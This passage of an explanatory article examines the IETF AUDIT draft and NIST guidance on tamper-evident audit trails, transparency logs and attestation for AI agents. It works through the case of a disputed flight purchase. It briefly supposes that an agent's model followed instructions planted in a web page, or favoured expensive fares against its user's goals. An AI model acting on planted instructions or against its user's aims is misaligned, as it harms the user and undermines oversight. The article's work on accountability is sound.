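Each handover involves two parties, so one party's record partly makes up for a missing record from the other. The remaining record is most useful when it is evidence against the party that wrote it. If the airline's records were missing, pay-agent's log entry for a business-class order would still be strong evidence against pay-agent's company, which had no reason to invent it.

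The records show where the mistake happened more clearly than why. Pay-agent's model might have misread the instruction, or it might have followed one planted in a web page. Kühlewind and Birkholz want interaction records to be able to include a model's reasoning, where the model exposes it, and to refer to tool output by its digest. If pay-agent's company kept the page as well as the digest, the auditor could check the page for planted text.

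A refund would still depend on the law. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a FIDO Alliance conference that credit card rules are what currently protect people against fraudulent purchases by agents, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Maya's ticket is a harder case than fraud, because her own agents ordered it within her limit.

### Why a signed log is not enough

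Trip-agent could sign every entry in its own log. The signature would stop an outsider from forging an entry, but the travel company controls trip-agent, the signing key and the disk that holds the log. On Friday, after Maya complains, an employee could change "business" to "economy" in the 09:13 entry, keep Wednesday's timestamp and sign the entry again. The new signature would be as valid as the old one. The employee could also delete the entry.

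An honest company also can't prove that it didn't do this. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent's records of its own actions can be useful to its operator but can't by themselves give a third party non-repudiation.

The AUDIT proposal calls for a separate auditing service that puts the agent's records into a standard form, signs them with its own key and registers them with a transparency log, preferably before they leave the systems where the agent runs. It also allows the program that hosts an agent to record it, if a transparency log holds the results. This is cheaper, but the company running the agent could then falsify an entry before registering it.

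In a third arrangement, each agent sends its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Pay-agent's company would then hold a copy of trip-agent's 09:13 record. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this requires more trust in the operators than an outside store would. It still seems an easy improvement on a private log, because if the travel company altered its record, it would have to explain why its copy differed from pay-agent's. The two companies could still agree to change both copies.

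### What a transparency log proves

A transparency log is a register that accepts new entries and lets people detect whether old ones have been changed or removed. The draft builds on SCITT, an IETF architecture originally designed for records about software and other goods in a supply chain.

Such logs commonly combine the digests of their entries in pairs. With *H* for the hash function again, and *d*1 to *d*4 for the digests of four records, the log computes:

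root = *H*(*H*(*d*1, *d*2), *H*(*d*3, *d*4))

It then signs the root. Suppose the 09:13 delegation record is the third entry. The log gives the travel company a receipt that contains *d*4, *H*(*d*1, *d*2) and the signed root. On Friday the auditor hashes the record the company hands over, combines the digest with *d*4 and *H*(*d*1, *d*2) to recompute the root, and compares it with the signed root. If someone had changed "business" to "economy", the record's digest would be different and the comparison would fail. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three records.

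The receipt proves that the record existed when the log registered it, but not that the record was true. It also doesn't preserve the text, so if the company deletes the record, the digest shows only that a record existed, not what it contained.

Attestation, which OIDC-A also recommends, at least partly addresses whether a record is true, because the record comes with evidence about the software that wrote it. Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation from transparency by the question each answers: "is this record authentic?" for attestation and "did this record exist as claimed?" for transparency.

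| What went wrong | Would attestation reveal it? | Would a transparency log reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company installed a recorder that always writes "economy" | Yes, if its measurement differs from the approved one | No, the log accepts the false record |
| An employee rewrote the record on Friday | Not reliably, if approved software signed the new version | Yes, the digest no longer matches |
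| The company never registered the record | No | Only if another record refers to the missing one |
| Trip-agent took "cheap" to mean "good value" | No | No |

The draft accepts attestation at levels of assurance that range from hardware evidence down to an agent's own signed statement, so an auditor who sees the word "attested" has to find out which level was used.

The log's operator could also cheat by showing Maya's auditor one version of the register and everybody else another. The draft's answer is for companies that worry about this to register records with several logs and compare them. Another answer is to have outside witnesses keep the signed roots. Traefik Labs announced a product of this kind in September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* (2026). Traefik sells a gateway that agents' requests pass through.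 The product sends digests of the gateway's logs to a transparency log, while the logs themselves stay with the customer. Separately run witnesses let an outsider check that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history the witnesses have already seen, even if the customer controls both the log and its signing key.

Traefik's gateway also records the requests it refused and the policy behind each refusal. In Maya's case, if the gateway had blocked an attempt to buy a €900 ticket a minute before the €396 order, an investigator would look much more closely at pay-agent. But the gateway can record only the requests that pass through it, and Help Net Security notes that a full investigation needs the application's own records of the outcome. The announcement gives no test results.

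### The draft's sample token

The user and the agent should both be easy to find in an AUDIT token. In their description of the roles, Kühlewind and Birkholz make the user, if the user is a person, the `sub` of every token issued for the job. Their sample token does something else:

```
 "sub":   "agent-42"
 "audit": { "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "agent-42"] }
```

The agent is in `sub`, and the user appears only in a list that is there for tracing. The text also says that the cryptographic delegation chain stays in the `act` claim, but the sample has no such claim. A service that follows OAuth's token exchange would take this for the token of an agent acting on its own behalf. For Maya, the same token would be much clearer in this form:

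```
 "sub":   "maya-4821"
 "act":   { "sub": "trip-agent" }
 "audit": { "trace_id": "trip-7f3a" }
```

The draft acknowledges that the field names and encodings in its samples are placeholders, but the samples also contain small mistakes. The token's `exp` value falls on 14 May 2024, two years before the expiry time in its authorization field. The sequence of events in the sample records, which share one trace identifier, is also odd when the records are put in order.

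| Time | Sample record |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Agent-42 creates a calendar event, with permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Agent-42 gives a sub-agent permission to send email |
| 10:02 | The user approves writing to the calendar; until now, the permission was only to read it |

An auditor who took these records at face value would report that agent-42 changed the calendar two minutes before the user allowed it. The auditor would also ask how agent-42 could pass on permission to send email, since no record shows that it had that permission. These are mistakes in an early draft, but they illustrate how the method is supposed to work, because the problems appear only when someone compares records that each look fine alone.

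The auditor also can't tell from the name "agent-42" which replica acted. An agent that signs its own records must use a key tied to its workload credential, but that key identifies the replica only if each replica has its own. If a separate auditing service signs the record instead, the record may have no agent signature to trace. Putting an instance ID in the `actor` field would be simpler, and the format allows it.

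### The limits that the draft admits

Kühlewind and Birkholz list three problems that their architecture doesn't solve.

A company can refuse to record what happened. If the airline's booking service had marked the fare as cancellable when pay-agent ordered it, but the airline kept no record, the auditor would have only pay-agent's account. The protocol cannot force a company to record something that will cost it money. A contract or a regulation could, for instance by treating a missing record as evidence against whoever should have kept it.

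All the operators can also collude. If the travel company, pay-agent's company and the airline agreed on the same false story and registered it on Wednesday, the receipts would all be valid. This would be far too elaborate for one €396 ticket. Collusion becomes easier when one company plays several roles, which the draft allows.

The architecture also doesn't ensure that the model behind the agent acts in line with its user's goals. A model could favor expensive fares for reasons nobody intended and still leave accurate records each time. Those records would at least help someone notice the pattern. If 300 of the travel company's customers asked for cheap flights and 90 of them got business class, an investigator would have a reason to test the model.

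The draft also leaves live enforcement out of scope. The records would help Maya on Friday, but they wouldn't enforce a price cap or a rule such as "economy only" when the order is placed on Wednesday.

### The privacy objection

The trace identifier that helps the auditor would also help anyone else trying to track Maya's activity. Like a long-lived instance ID, it would let the airline, the hotel and any other company involved in the same job match their records.

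Flanagan's worry about linked records applies here too, but she also gives what may be the best reason for accepting some of the risk. When an agent exceeds a budget or buys something its user had ruled out, people need to know who was involved and what authority each had before they can decide who should pay. Still, she warns that the data companies exchange to establish trust in an agent could reveal its user, even where a service needs to know only that its caller is an agent.

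Kühlewind and Birkholz concede most of this. Even if a record contains no names, the context sent with a request reveals that a larger job exists, roughly how big it is and which agents have already worked on it. They compare this context with the tracing systems engineers use to find slow servers, and note that companies already use such data to profile accounts. They suggest several remedies.

| Remedy | What it hides | What an audit then requires |
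|---|---|---|
| A different identifier for each service | The airline and hotel can't match records by identifier | Someone who kept the list of which identifiers belong together |
| Encrypting the trace identifier to an auditor | Services can't read it | The auditor's private key |
| Registering only a digest | Readers of the transparency log can't see the conversation | The original record |
| Replacing the list of agents with a meaningless identifier at the company's boundary | The airline can't see which agents came earlier | The originating company's own list |

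These remedies can still leak information. If trip-agent encrypts the identifier once and sends everybody the same encrypted string, the airline and hotel can match that string, so trip-agent has to encrypt the identifier afresh for each service. A digest of a short, predictable record is also weak protection, because anyone can guess "book one cheap flight, at most €400", hash the guess and compare. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing it prevents this. Registration also reveals that something happened at 09:13, whatever the record contains.

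Deciding who keeps the lists is harder. If only the travel company has the list that connects the airline's identifier to Maya's request, the auditor depends on a company that may be at fault. The travel company could register a digest of its list when it makes the booking. It could then keep the list private until a dispute, but it couldn't substitute a different one on Friday. Losing the list would still break the chain, so a company that handles purchases would be wise to leave a copy, encrypted to an auditor, with someone else.

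### A declined request and a session in San Francisco

AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) is a working group that Kühlewind and Birkholz hope to start. New IETF groups often begin with a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session, in which participants discuss whether there is a problem the IETF should work on.

Kühlewind (2026) requested such a session in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* on 22 May 2026, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents, and expected about 100 people. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's history lists no reason.

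Her request names six existing groups whose technology overlaps with the proposal, including the groups for OAuth, workload identity, transparency logs and attestation. She says the only entirely new part would be the data model for the records. The rest would be extensions to OAuth and web headers, and profiles, which are rules for using an existing standard in a particular setting. The case for having one group own the record format, rather than dividing the work among the existing groups, seems fairly good, because the airline's order and Maya's request fall under different groups' standards and the value of AUDIT lies in linking the two.

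The proposal was discussed in a session at IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, according to the IETF. The published agenda totals 90 minutes and excludes presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind was to present the architecture, three other speakers had five minutes each for use cases, and half an hour was set aside for open discussion of the group's scope and charter. Attendees' answers to the final questions usually show whether they want a working group. Flanagan confirms in her 1 December post that the session took place, but she doesn't report the answers or any decision to form the group. The architecture remains an individual draft, and version 01 expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz update it.

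### NIST's questions and its ten tenets

While the IETF discussed who should write a standard, NIST was asking companies what they needed from one. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a project to build example systems from commercial products. They asked how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie an agent's action to a human's authorization so that nobody could later deny it. AUDIT addresses nearly the same questions. Their list of standards to consider included OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but none for audit records or transparency logs.

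The February plan also wouldn't have covered Maya. Booth and colleagues limited its first stage to agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars, analyse security data or deploy software, and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. An employer that controls the agent, the tools and the log has a much easier task than an airline that receives an order from a stranger's agent.

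The conference programme for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, gives the number of formal responses as over 600. Biometric Update reports that Galluzzo told the FIDO conference about around 650 emails, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed about whether to extend existing standards or replace them, and more favoured extending them. NIST decided to include consumer uses.

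In its August post, NIST warned of the reflexive approvals that South foresaw. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, such approvals can weaken accountability and non-repudiation. An authorization-transition record can prove that Maya tapped "approve" at 09:13:40. If it was her thirtieth request that morning, the record is poor evidence that she knew she was buying business class. An auditor would learn more if the record also included what the screen showed her and how many requests she had approved in the previous hour.

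NIST then published ten principles on 27 October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, which people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should set an agent's permissions independently of the agent's own plans. It should also keep a tamper-evident trail of everything the agent does, and the agent itself must have no way to change that trail.

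"Tamper-evident" is more realistic than the February paper's "tamper-proof", since a company can always damage files on its own disks and a log can at most reveal the damage. But the agent's company may still be able to alter a trail that the agent can't. Such a trail is probably good enough for an employer investigating its own calendar assistant. In Maya's dispute, the company is one of the suspects, so she would also need the outside log or the independent auditing service that Kühlewind and Birkholz describe.

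NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with working examples, according to Biometric Update.
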